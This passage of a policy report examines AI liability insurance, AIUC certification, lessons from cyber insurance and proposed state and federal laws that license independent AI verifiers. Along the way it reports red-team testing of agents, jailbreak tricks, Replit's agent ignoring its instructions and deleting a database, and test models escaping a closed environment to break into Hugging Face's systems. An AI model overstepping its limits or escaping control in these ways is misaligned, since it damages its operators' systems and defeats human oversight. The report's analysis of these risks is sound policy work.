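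AIUC's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, uses the risk of an agent paying an unauthorized refund to show how the controls work together. The company must restrict the agent to approved payment tools, limit the number or value of its transactions, and record every use of a tool. It may also require a person to approve sensitive payments. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The company fixes what the tester finds, the tester tries again, and a report lists the remaining risk.

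For certification, the company chooses an outside auditor accredited by AIUC, who collects evidence about the controls and writes the report. AIUC runs the technical tests itself. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* describes about 5,000 tests, including attempts to persuade the agent to ignore its restrictions, make it invent facts and extract private data. AI systems run and analyse the tests, and people make the final check.

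Companies must undergo repeated testing to stay certified. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, says it must be tested at least quarterly and fully audited every year to keep its certificate. The standard now includes requirements specific to coding agents, so Cursor may have to meet new requirements at each evaluation.

The test results then go to insurers. AIUC's account of the process doesn't include a pricing formula, but an example shows how tests could help insurers set a price. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, and in one out of 100 the customer tries to get a refund they aren't owed. In tests, the agent gives in 2 percent of the time, so it would pay 200 improper refunds a year. If the average refund is $100, the expected loss is $20,000, and the insurer adds its costs and profit to that. An agent that gave in half as often would be cheaper to insure.

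The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance this way, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Its customers use more than three million of its voice agents for jobs such as customer support and scheduling. After the agents were tested in more than 5,000 simulations, insurers offered a policy that covers the agents' actions, such as giving a caller incorrect information. This is close to what the optimists predicted, because ElevenLabs wanted to reassure its business customers and had to submit to testing to get the cover.

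### One firm writes the standard and sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this the most serious weakness in the arrangement, and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from certificates and policies has a reason to let customers pass. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

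AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rating agencies didn't have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. Insurers also helped found Underwriters Laboratories, so it isn't unusual for people with money at stake to write safety standards.

The reply would be stronger if AIUC carried the losses itself. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of other insurers. Those insurers ordinarily pay most or all of the claims. AIUC had raised only about €47 million by September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, so a single $50 million claim could use up most or all of that. Too many claims would still hurt AIUC, since the insurers behind it could stop working with it, but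 that might happen years after AIUC had collected its fees.

Zeltser also notes that the company seeking a certificate decides which of its agents to submit, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A buyer could assume the certificate covers a product that nobody tested. Some requirements in the safety and society domains call for judgment, yet a company can satisfy them with documents alone. This is a particular weakness in the society domain, which is the closest to catastrophic risk.

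### What other insurers sell

AIUC has several competitors, which don't all insure the same thing. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Suppose a software company promises banks that its model will catch 95 percent of fraudulent payments, and the model catches only 90 percent. The company owes the banks compensation, which Munich Re covers. Nobody has to prove negligence, because the contract states the level of performance.

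Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, backed by Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market. Armilla tests a customer's models before covering them and refuses anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, started selling policies in January 2026. CFC, an established specialist insurer, has extended its intellectual property cover to AI.

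| Insurer | What triggers payment | Who is insured | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | An agent's invented facts, data leak or copyright infringement | Companies with certified agents | $50 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model misses a promised level of performance | Companies that made the promise | Set for each promise |
| Armilla | A model error or agent failure that leads to a claim | Companies that sell or use AI | $25 million |
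| Testudo | A liability claim over AI | Mid-sized businesses | Not given |
| CFC | An intellectual property claim involving AI | Companies accused of infringement | Not given |

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats, such as invented facts, stolen data and deepfake fraud. For each combination, three people judged whether the product covered the threat, excluded it or left the matter unclear. AIUC claimed to cover 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and aiSure 12. The researchers report no financial interest in any of the insurers.

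Insurers took some public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed cover in 53 percent of those, excluded it in 20 percent and left it unclear in the rest. These percentages don't measure the market. Leung and colleagues chose 14 of the 26 products because they offer AI cover, so one would expect a figure of about half. The percentages also don't show how many policies anyone has sold.

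The study is also limited because it records what insurers say in public, mostly in marketing, and not the terms of their contracts. If a product page mentions the threat of invented facts, Leung and colleagues count it as covered, even though an exclusion in the contract might defeat a particular claim. They say that a check of actual contracts would find substantially less cover. This limitation is important because affirmative cover is meant to remove doubt about what the policy includes.

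The insurers also haven't published claims data that would show whether their prices are right. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be underreported because it seldom makes the news, but insurers don't seem to be basing their coverage very closely on the incidents.

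The market is still growing. Cowbell, another insurer, will sell a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy may cover misdirected payments, runaway charges for using AI, and claims for injury or property damage. Deloitte, a consulting firm, forecasts that yearly premiums for AI insurance worldwide could reach $4.8 billion by 2032, according to Newsmax. That would be less than a third of the figure Abraham and Sharkey give for American cyber insurance today.

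### From business errors to catastrophe

Most of these policies insure businesses against mistakes by the AI products they sell or use. The optimists need a further argument to show that insurers will also cover a frontier developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid.

The specialist insurers' limits are far too low to cover a catastrophe. AIUC offers up to $50 million, which is a tenth of this report's $500 million threshold for a catastrophic loss and a fortieth of the $2 billion that Trout wants developers to carry. OpenAI already has roughly $300 million of cover, six times AIUC's limit. Even some ordinary lawsuits seek more than the specialists offer. PYMNTS reports that a solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million, claiming that Google's AI search summaries defamed it.

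Insurers can raise their limits, and Trout and colleagues think they could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. But expected premiums are small. If Deloitte's forecast is right, a single $20 billion loss would exceed four years of premiums from all AI policies worldwide.

Experience with small losses could help with large ones. People whose job is to trick AI customer service agents learn how to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and some of those tricks might work on a model that refuses to help make a pathogen. They would still need biologists to judge whether the answers would help a terrorist, and access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones.

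AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a company has its agent under control. The agent's tools, permissions and human supervisors also matter. Conversely, an insurer might find that a bank's agent is safe because it can't pay out more than $100, but learn nothing about what the same model could do for someone who removed that limit.

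Claims data would be less helpful than testing. An insurer could use a thousand claims over improper refunds to predict the cost of the next one, but would learn very little from them about the chance of a pandemic. Trout and colleagues also expect claims data to go out of date quickly as the technology changes. Detailed reports of how agents failed may be more useful than the sums paid. Replit's agent caused a small loss when it disregarded its instructions and deleted a database, but a more capable model that failed in the same way could do much greater damage.

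Standards may carry over best, because courts now lack a settled practice to judge negligence against, and standards could provide one. If most companies adopted a common way of testing and controlling agents, a court could ask why one developer hadn't. AIUC-1 currently covers customers' agents, so it would need additions for this purpose, such as requirements for how a developer secures a model before release.

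More basically, insurers might not care whether the underlying models are safe. Three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could lead thousands of policyholders to file claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses insurers would suffer. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now, because insurers could not bear them. That advice is prudent, but an insurer that follows it has little financial reason to press a developer to prevent these failures.

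Trout and colleagues also want insurers to work with model developers, who could supply data on how policyholders use AI. This would give insurers closer ties to the frontier companies, but it would not oblige those companies to buy insurance themselves or to let an underwriter examine their unreleased models.

The copyright example shows why they might not bother. Microsoft could make a credible promise without buying insurance, while smaller companies needed an insurer. The largest frontier developers can likewise reassure business customers about ordinary losses without insurance. Those customers have no particular reason to demand cover for harm to strangers. Franklin's homeowners, by contrast, bought fire insurance because their own houses might burn down.

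## The case that insurers will not make developers safer

Even if the largest developers did buy catastrophe cover, it might not make them safer. Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy, extend the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using the history of cyber insurance as evidence. Abraham also expects, with Sharkey, that AI cover will grow as cyber cover did. This is compatible with his earlier argument, because insurers can pay claims reliably without preventing the harm that leads to them.

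The sceptics are answering Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, whose 2012 article appears in condensed form as the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that government regulators usually have no special knowledge of the conduct they regulate and aren't paid by results, whereas insurers have to study a risk to price it and lose money when they get it wrong.

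Abraham and Schwarcz reply that most of what insurers do about risk only counteracts the carelessness that insurance causes. An uninsured company facing a possible loss of $10 million would bear all of it, but under a policy with a $1 million retention it would bear only the first $1 million. The retention makes the company more careful than full cover would, but less careful than it was before it bought the policy. According to Trout, Abraham and Schwarcz see a retention as a gap in the insurance rather than a safety measure. He thinks they underrate it, since even a small retention can change behaviour a good deal.

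### Why competing insurers spend little on prevention

Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers spend less on prevention because they foresee that a rival could take the customer before the spending pays off. Suppose an insurer spends $200,000 helping a hospital rebuild its computer network, and expects this to reduce claims by $100,000 a year. It needs the hospital to stay for two years to break even. At the first renewal, a rival that spent nothing can see that the hospital has become a better risk and offer it a lower premium. Trout adds that the hospital might also decide it is now safe enough to do without insurance.

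Competition also discourages insurers from examining clients closely, because a company that wants cyber cover can choose an insurer that sends a form over one that sends engineers for a week. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, and that many insurers use questionnaires instead of more accurate methods to avoid upsetting customers. Insurers have more bargaining power when cover is scarce, but they tend to lose it once competitors return.

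Courts can hold an insurer liable when it undertakes serious safety work for a policyholder, and Trout lists this among the reasons insurers hold back from such work.

### When lawyers cost less than safeguards

An insurer can sometimes cut its payouts more cheaply through legal work than by preventing accidents. Suppose a developer's accidents lead to expected damages of $16 million a year. Better testing would cost $10 million and prevent three-quarters of the accidents, saving $12 million, so it is worth paying for. But for $1 million, lawyers could control every internal investigation so that victims find less evidence, halving the damages to $8 million. Testing would then save only $6 million, less than it costs. The insurer would pay for the lawyers and skip the testing, and there would be as many accidents as before.

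Something like this has happened in cyber insurance, where insurers often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after a breach. Trout, who disagrees with the sceptics about much else, concedes that these lawyers sometimes stop the outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. The company then can't learn from the attack. The insurer can learn less too. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers' claims files don't always record which safeguards were in place.

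Insurance against claims by employees has a similar problem. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh, who found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued for discrimination and did much less to promote a healthy workplace.

### What cyber insurers asked for and what they could check

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Customers who learned of a theft could sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that found a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

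In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would not only pay legal bills but also learn from claims which security tools worked, and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, whereas a regulation might take many years to pass.

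The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer discounts for better security. They asked customers dozens of questions, such as whether they encrypted their data, patched their software and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts still required only a password. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones, so they set premiums by revenue and industry. Two retailers with the same revenue would pay about the same premium, even if one spent $2 million more on security.

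A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the insurers. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout mostly blames the Covid-19 pandemic, which moved staff onto poorly secured home networks and frightened people, making them easier to deceive. The pandemic may explain much of the losses in 2020 and 2021, but it can't explain why claims began rising in 2019.

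The best example of insurers improving security is multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says it became standard because insurers in the 2010s were nervous about risks they couldn't assess. Trout adds that insurers now also agree on requiring endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Insurers can enforce such requirements without pricing each customer accurately, by refusing to cover anyone who lacks the safeguard.

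Wolff's own earlier work supports part of this more favourable account. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites it as showing that cyber insurers assess specific technical controls and consider them when setting coverage and prices. The same article notes that insurers have struggled to work out which controls reduce risk the most, even as their questionnaires have grown more detailed. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says that regulators became more active after a cyberattack on a major American oil pipeline, so insurers were not solely responsible for later improvements.

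### Ransom payments

Insurers may even have helped ransomware attackers. Suppose criminals demand $1 million and rebuilding the locked systems would cost $3 million. Paying the ransom saves the insurer $2 million on that claim, but it also funds the criminals and encourages them to attack someone else. CSIS summarizes Schwarcz and Wolff as saying that insurers routinely reimbursed ransoms and so arguably financed the ransomware business. CSIS does not estimate what share of ransom money came from insurers or how much less crime there would have been without it, so the "arguably" is warranted.

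*Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that the usual remedies for moral hazard, such as retentions and required precautions, are poorly suited to this problem because the insurance has changed the criminal's behaviour, and a retention only makes the policyholder more careful. Kidnap insurance raises the same difficulty, but Trout cites research suggesting that insurers there have managed to limit it, partly because a few of them control the market.

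This part of the cyber record probably has little bearing on catastrophic AI risk, because liability insurance pays the victims of an attack and not the attackers. The exception would be a policy that also covered extortion, for example by thieves who had stolen a developer's model and threatened to publish it.

### What kind of evidence this is

Schwarcz and Wolff argue mainly from the history of a market: what insurers asked customers, how they set premiums and what happened when claims rose. This is good evidence that insurers didn't do what officials hoped for in 2012, but it can't show how secure the insured companies would have been without insurance. That would require comparing similar companies with and without cover, and neither of their essays reports such a comparison.

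Trout defends cyber insurers with market data, which don't show whether the insurers made their customers safer. He cites the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses and WannaCry about $60 million, yet the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 percent, lower than in the years before. Insurers had evidently charged enough, but they could have achieved the same ratio either by making customers safer or by charging careless customers a lot. Trout accepts that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers priced individual companies.

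A study of American car insurance comes closer to measuring prevention. Some insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who agree to be monitored. Trout reports that the drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer once the monitoring started. A car insurer can record how a customer drives, whereas most cyber insurers had only the customer's answers. But better technology may not be enough. Trout also cites a 2021 study by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which found that cyber insurers' growing use of data and technology had made little difference to what they did about security.

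### Why AI could be harder

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do worse with AI, except for harms that are frequent and visible, such as crashes of self-driving cars. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and sometimes nobody knows that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out.

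Insurers also know less about what to require. Multi-factor authentication is a well-understood defence against stolen passwords, but there is no equivalent for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which only 20 percent of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models. The survey is better evidence about ordinary businesses than about frontier developers, which have far more expertise.

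Few insurers know much about their customers' AI. CSIS describes a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, in which respondents said underwriters collected little data on how customers used AI. Beazley, a specialist insurer, now asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before covering them. This is an improvement, but cyber insurance began with similar questions too. The most capable models are even harder to assess because developers restrict access to them. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all.

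Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that AI risk might be easier for insurers than cyber risk in one respect, because many AI failures are accidents, while cyberattacks almost always involve an opponent who adapts to new defences. They doubt this will help much, because the technology changes so quickly that old accidents are a poor guide to new ones. AI losses also fall under several kinds of policy, so insurers have fewer chances to build expertise in one place.

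Schwarcz and Wolff instead want governments to regulate before harm occurs, by requiring companies to report incidents and to carry out audits and tests. They think California was wise to emphasise reporting over liability in its 2025 law. That law is a weak deterrent by itself, because it limits the fine to $1 million even for an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage. Schwarcz and Wolff also admit that regulators face much the same difficulty as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require.

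### Can crude pricing slow developers down?

Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to tell which developers are careful, but argues that they can still charge more to developers that do more. Economists distinguish how carefully people drive from how many miles they drive, and a premium based on mileage reduces accidents even if it doesn't depend on care. A premium based on a developer's size would likewise make expansion more expensive, which Trout thinks could help slow the race between AI companies.

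The brake would be very weak at the sums he proposes. If Anthropic's premium for a $2 billion policy rose in proportion to its revenue, every extra $1 billion of sales would add $2 million to $3 million to the premium. Even a much higher rate wouldn't change this greatly, because nobody would sensibly pay more than $2 billion a year for a $2 billion policy, and that is only about 3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion.

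Revenue may also be a poor measure of a developer's risk. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The test would not have raised a premium based on revenue. Insurers could instead charge by the computing power a developer uses, including in training and testing, but the developer would have to disclose it.

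### Can insurers get better at checking?

CSIS agrees with the sceptics' account of cyber insurance but draws a different conclusion. It argues that cyber insurers failed to improve security because they had no way to verify what customers told them, no shared data on incidents and no standards that an auditor could check. Governments could help build these for AI from the start. The argument suits Fathom, which funded the report, but it is plausible on its merits.

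Elsewhere in the same report, CSIS gives cyber insurers far more credit, saying that their requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice for years. Both claims could be true if companies did what insurers asked but didn't become much more secure. In that case, better verification would only confirm that companies were meeting the wrong requirements.

Trout says cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses themselves, with help from the large cloud companies that already hold much of the information. An AI insurer could do something similar by regularly attacking a developer's public models to test their safeguards. It would learn less from these attacks about whether the developer protects its unreleased models from theft, or whether managers would delay a launch after a bad test result.

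### One insurer and a handful of developers

Abraham and Schwarcz criticise ordinary insurers that compete for many customers, not specialised ones such as Trout's proposed mutual. The mutual would have perhaps five customers, so it would avoid some of the problems that cyber insurers have.

An insurer would not fear losing customers to a rival if the law required cover and only one insurer sold it. Trout cites research, including a study of public housing insurance in Switzerland, that found monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses. Without a mandate, a developer that disliked the inspections could still leave and insure itself.

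A mutual could still face pressure to keep inspections light. A cyber insurer worries that a demanding assessment will annoy its customers, and in a mutual the customers would elect the board. Each of the five developers might want strict checks on the others, but all five might prefer cheap, undemanding inspections to having outsiders examine their own unreleased models.

The insurer could at least afford proper inspections. A small business that pays $5,000 for a cyber policy can't expect its insurer to spend $20,000 examining its network, but 5% of a developer's premium of $120 million to $200 million would provide $6 million to $10 million a year for inspecting that one company. The policy or the law would still have to require the developer to give inspectors access.

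Having so few customers would make it harder to learn which safeguards work. A cyber insurer with 10,000 customers can, if it keeps good records, compare the losses of those that use a safeguard with the losses of those that don't. An insurer with five customers and no catastrophes has no such losses to compare, so it would have to rely on tests and near misses. Trout points out that tests are much easier to run on AI than on nuclear plants, since anyone with access can attack a live model cheaply. Tests are good at finding safeguards that fail, but passing them doesn't prove that a safeguard will stop a determined attacker or work on next year's model.

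The sceptics' strongest argument against a single insurer is that reducing liability can be cheaper than reducing harm. Under a negligence rule, the insurer could still keep standards low, though Trout allows for exceptions, such as when higher standards would make its losses less volatile. His main remedy is strict liability, but victims would still have to show that the developer's model was involved, so the developer and its insurer could still benefit from missing records. Trout and the sceptics both want the law to require more disclosure, which would make it harder for an insurer's lawyers to hide the facts of an accident.

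## The case for licensing independent verifiers now

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI safer, and would rather have governments require audits and tests before harm occurs. Governments could license private bodies to do this checking. The current bills call these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. A verifier needs expert staff and access to a developer's models, but it doesn't need a record of past claims or $2 billion to pay victims. Supporters therefore expect verifiers to be useful well before anyone sells catastrophe insurance on that scale.

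### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private firms, which would compete to find the best methods for achieving results the government set. Under self-regulation, by contrast, the regulated company chooses its own goals. Hadfield and Clark hoped that a market would attract money and talent to AI regulation.

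Suppose a government decides that driverless trucks may cause no more than one death per 200 million miles. One private regulator inspects the software before each update, while another monitors the trucks remotely and orders dangerous ones off the road. The government doesn't need to know in advance which method is better. After a few years it can count the deaths and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose trucks exceed the limit.

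This is much harder with catastrophes. A government could decide that no model may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping to cause mass casualties. But a model 100 times as dangerous would still have a 99 percent chance of getting through the year without a disaster, so its verifier could do careless work for a long time and keep a clean record. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which takes the expertise it hoped they would supply. Hadfield and Clark say in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that they don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk may be one of the harder cases.

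Dean Ball proposed a related system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Ball compares it to bank supervision, and Fathom turned it into model legislation. Ball's acknowledgements name Fathom as one of his three institutional homes, and Fathom also funded the CSIS report that recommends IVOs. Ball and the CSIS report therefore don't support the model independently of Fathom, though their arguments may still be right.

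Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy oversight, while Fathom mostly wants companies to volunteer for it in return for a legal benefit. Under Fathom's proposal, the maker of a product that passes verification would get either a rebuttable presumption that the product complied with the rules or evidence to use in court.

### What verification would do in a lawsuit

Suppose a state wants to stop AI models from giving criminals serious help with attacks on hospital computers. It licenses a verifier, which has to turn this aim into a test. The verifier decides that a model passes if security experts working for the verifier get a working attack out of it no more than five times in 1,000 attempts.

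A developer pays the verifier's fee and gives it access to a model. The experts succeed in 30 of their 1,000 attempts. The developer adds a second system that watches for suspicious requests, and in the next round the experts succeed only twice. The verifier certifies the model against cyberattacks, and the developer agrees to report any serious weakness it discovers later.

A year later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, causing $40 million in losses, and the hospital sues. Its lawyers find an email showing that the developer's managers knew of a weakness and postponed a $200,000 repair. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital would only have to show that its claim was more likely true than not, and the email would be good evidence of carelessness.

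Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes something in the developer's favour unless the hospital proves otherwise. The effect depends on what the court assumes and how much proof it demands. The earliest version of California's SB 813 would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The hospital could have used the email to rebut that presumption.

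Ohio's House Bill 628 would give the developer much more protection. As CSIS describes the bill, the court would presume that the developer was not liable at all for harms in the verified category. To overcome this, the hospital would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or concealment of a material risk discovered after verification. The hospital might win if the managers had hidden the weakness, but it would probably lose, despite the email, if they had told the verifier about it and then carelessly delayed the repair.

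A certificate against cyberattacks would give the developer no such protection if someone used the same model to make a pathogen.

### The laws and bills so far

Some lawmakers have set up licensing for verifiers but don't require anyone to use them, while others require audits by auditors who don't need a license.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo checks | Who licenses the checkers | Legal effect | Status and start |
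|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | Verification has defined weight as evidence | Signed June 2026; pilot from July 2027 |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Nobody | Attorney general | Presumption against liability | In committee in early August 2026 |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case | Signed September 2026; criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 |
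| California, AB 1405 | Nobody; the act regulates auditors | Government Operations Agency, through a registry | Only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law | Signed September 2026; registry due by January 2029 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Nobody | No legal benefit from passing | Signed July 2026; annual audits from 2028 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, according to CSIS (unconfirmed) | Nobody | No legal benefit from passing | January 2027 |
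| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Not law; first check within a year of enactment |

California's final act is far weaker than earlier accounts suggest. Before the governor signed SB 813, CSIS thought certification would confer a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but the governor signed it on September 9. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no presumption of any kind. Under it, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A court hearing the hospital's case would weigh the audit alongside the email.

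The final act also leaves out much of what Hadfield and Clark wanted from government. The first version required verifiers to submit plans for mitigating specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that operate autonomously or copy themselves out of the developer's control. By June 2026, the bill instead had a state commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final act sets out how the Government Operations Agency should decide who qualifies as a verifier, and has working groups help identify standards, but it does not require the agency to set an acceptable level of risk.

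Perhaps for that reason, the Senate approved the final bill 37 to 0, after passing an earlier version 31 to 7 with technology trade associations opposed. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut's governor had signed the IVO pilot three months earlier.

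Illinois takes the opposite approach to Connecticut and California. It requires frontier developers to be audited, but CSIS objects that the state neither licenses the auditors nor sets standards for their independence. A developer could meet the requirement by choosing a friendly reviewer. CSIS says the same of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026). But CSIS doesn't cite a provision that requires audits in New York, so that claim is uncertain.

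The federal draft would license verifiers and require some developers to hire them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on June 4, 2026, as the Great American AI Act. Developers above the revenue threshold would have to retain a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and again every six months. The verifier would check whether the developer obeyed the law, whether its safety framework was adequate and whether it monitored risks properly. The developer would have to hand over unredacted material, with protection for trade secrets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could order another audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

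A single violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million under the draft. A rich developer could afford that, since it is about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion. But it is far more than the $1 million maximum penalty in California's 2025 law.

Obernolte and Trahan's proposal has since become a bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated July 22, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Weil reports that the bill keeps the duty to retain licensed verifiers. The June draft would also have suspended for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. CSIS thinks the suspension could affect the duties in Illinois and New York but probably not Connecticut's voluntary pilot. A federal law of this kind could therefore replace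 the state audits before they take place.

The dates weaken the claim that verifiers are ready to fill the gap now. If Congress passed the June draft in January 2027, developers would have until January 2028 to retain a verifier. The Illinois audits also begin in 2028. Connecticut's pilot starts sooner, but a frontier developer can ignore it. If dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, there would be perhaps one or two rounds of compulsory checks before then. Verifiers could start earlier if developers invited them, since nobody needs a state licence to test a model with its owner's consent.

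### Persuading developers to take part

A voluntary system has to offer developers something in return, because verification costs money and may uncover embarrassing problems. The verifier's report could also help a victim in court if it described a weakness that the developer never fixed. Ohio offers a lot of legal protection in exchange for verification, but California now offers very little, so a developer has little reason to seek a certificate there unless it brings a commercial advantage.

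Fathom expects verified products to have an advantage with customers. This is plausible for many of the harms on its list, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or products that leak private data. A school choosing a tutoring program would want to know whether an expert had checked it for both. As with insurance, the school has less reason to care whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid in another state.

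Voluntary verification would also tend to attract careful developers rather than reckless ones, because a company that expects to pass has more to gain from applying than one that expects to fail. This is the reverse of adverse selection in insurance, and it leaves the most dangerous developer unexamined. A state can attract more developers by offering greater protection from liability, but then victims lose more of their ability to sue. Compulsory verification avoids that tradeoff, which is a good reason to prefer the federal draft's approach for the few companies at the frontier.

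Some developers now say they would accept mandatory outside testing. Anthropic argued in 2024 that third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement, but that government and industry should experiment with it first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The California committee's analysis quotes him as saying that government should block the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, as it does with aircraft.

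Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those "converging" on independent verification. But a company can support outside testing without supporting a liability shield or a market in which it chooses its own tester. Amodei draws a comparison with aircraft regulation, which lets government stop a product, whereas a voluntary certificate only gives the developer an extra reason to improve it.

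### Weil's comparison with credit ratings

Weil thinks the IVO model would reward verifiers for being lenient. Like Zeltser in his criticism of AIUC, he points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Under most of the current proposals, a developer would likewise choose and pay its verifier, so competition meant to improve verifiers could instead make them more lenient.

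Suppose a verifier has three frontier developers as clients, each paying $6 million a year. It discovers that one of them cannot secure its models against theft, and refuses to certify it. If that developer moves to a rival verifier, the first verifier loses a third of its income. Its honesty may win it respect, but only a handful of other frontier developers could replace the lost business, and they have just seen it refuse a client a certificate.

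CSIS replies that no supervisor oversaw the rating agencies, whereas a public body would license IVOs and could punish bad ones. This overstates the difference. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised the leading rating agencies since the 1970s, but it did little to supervise them until shortly before the crisis. The episode is therefore better evidence against licensing without supervision than against licensing altogether.

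The Connecticut act and the Ohio bill, according to CSIS, prohibit a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they verify or working for them. Ohio would also require records to be kept for ten years, and would remove the presumption if the developer had deceived its verifier. These rules are sensible, but they don't address the problem Weil raises. An inspector who owns no shares in the developer still works for a firm that wants to keep it as a client. A developer can also shop around for a lenient verifier without deceiving anyone, so Ohio's rule on deception wouldn't apply.

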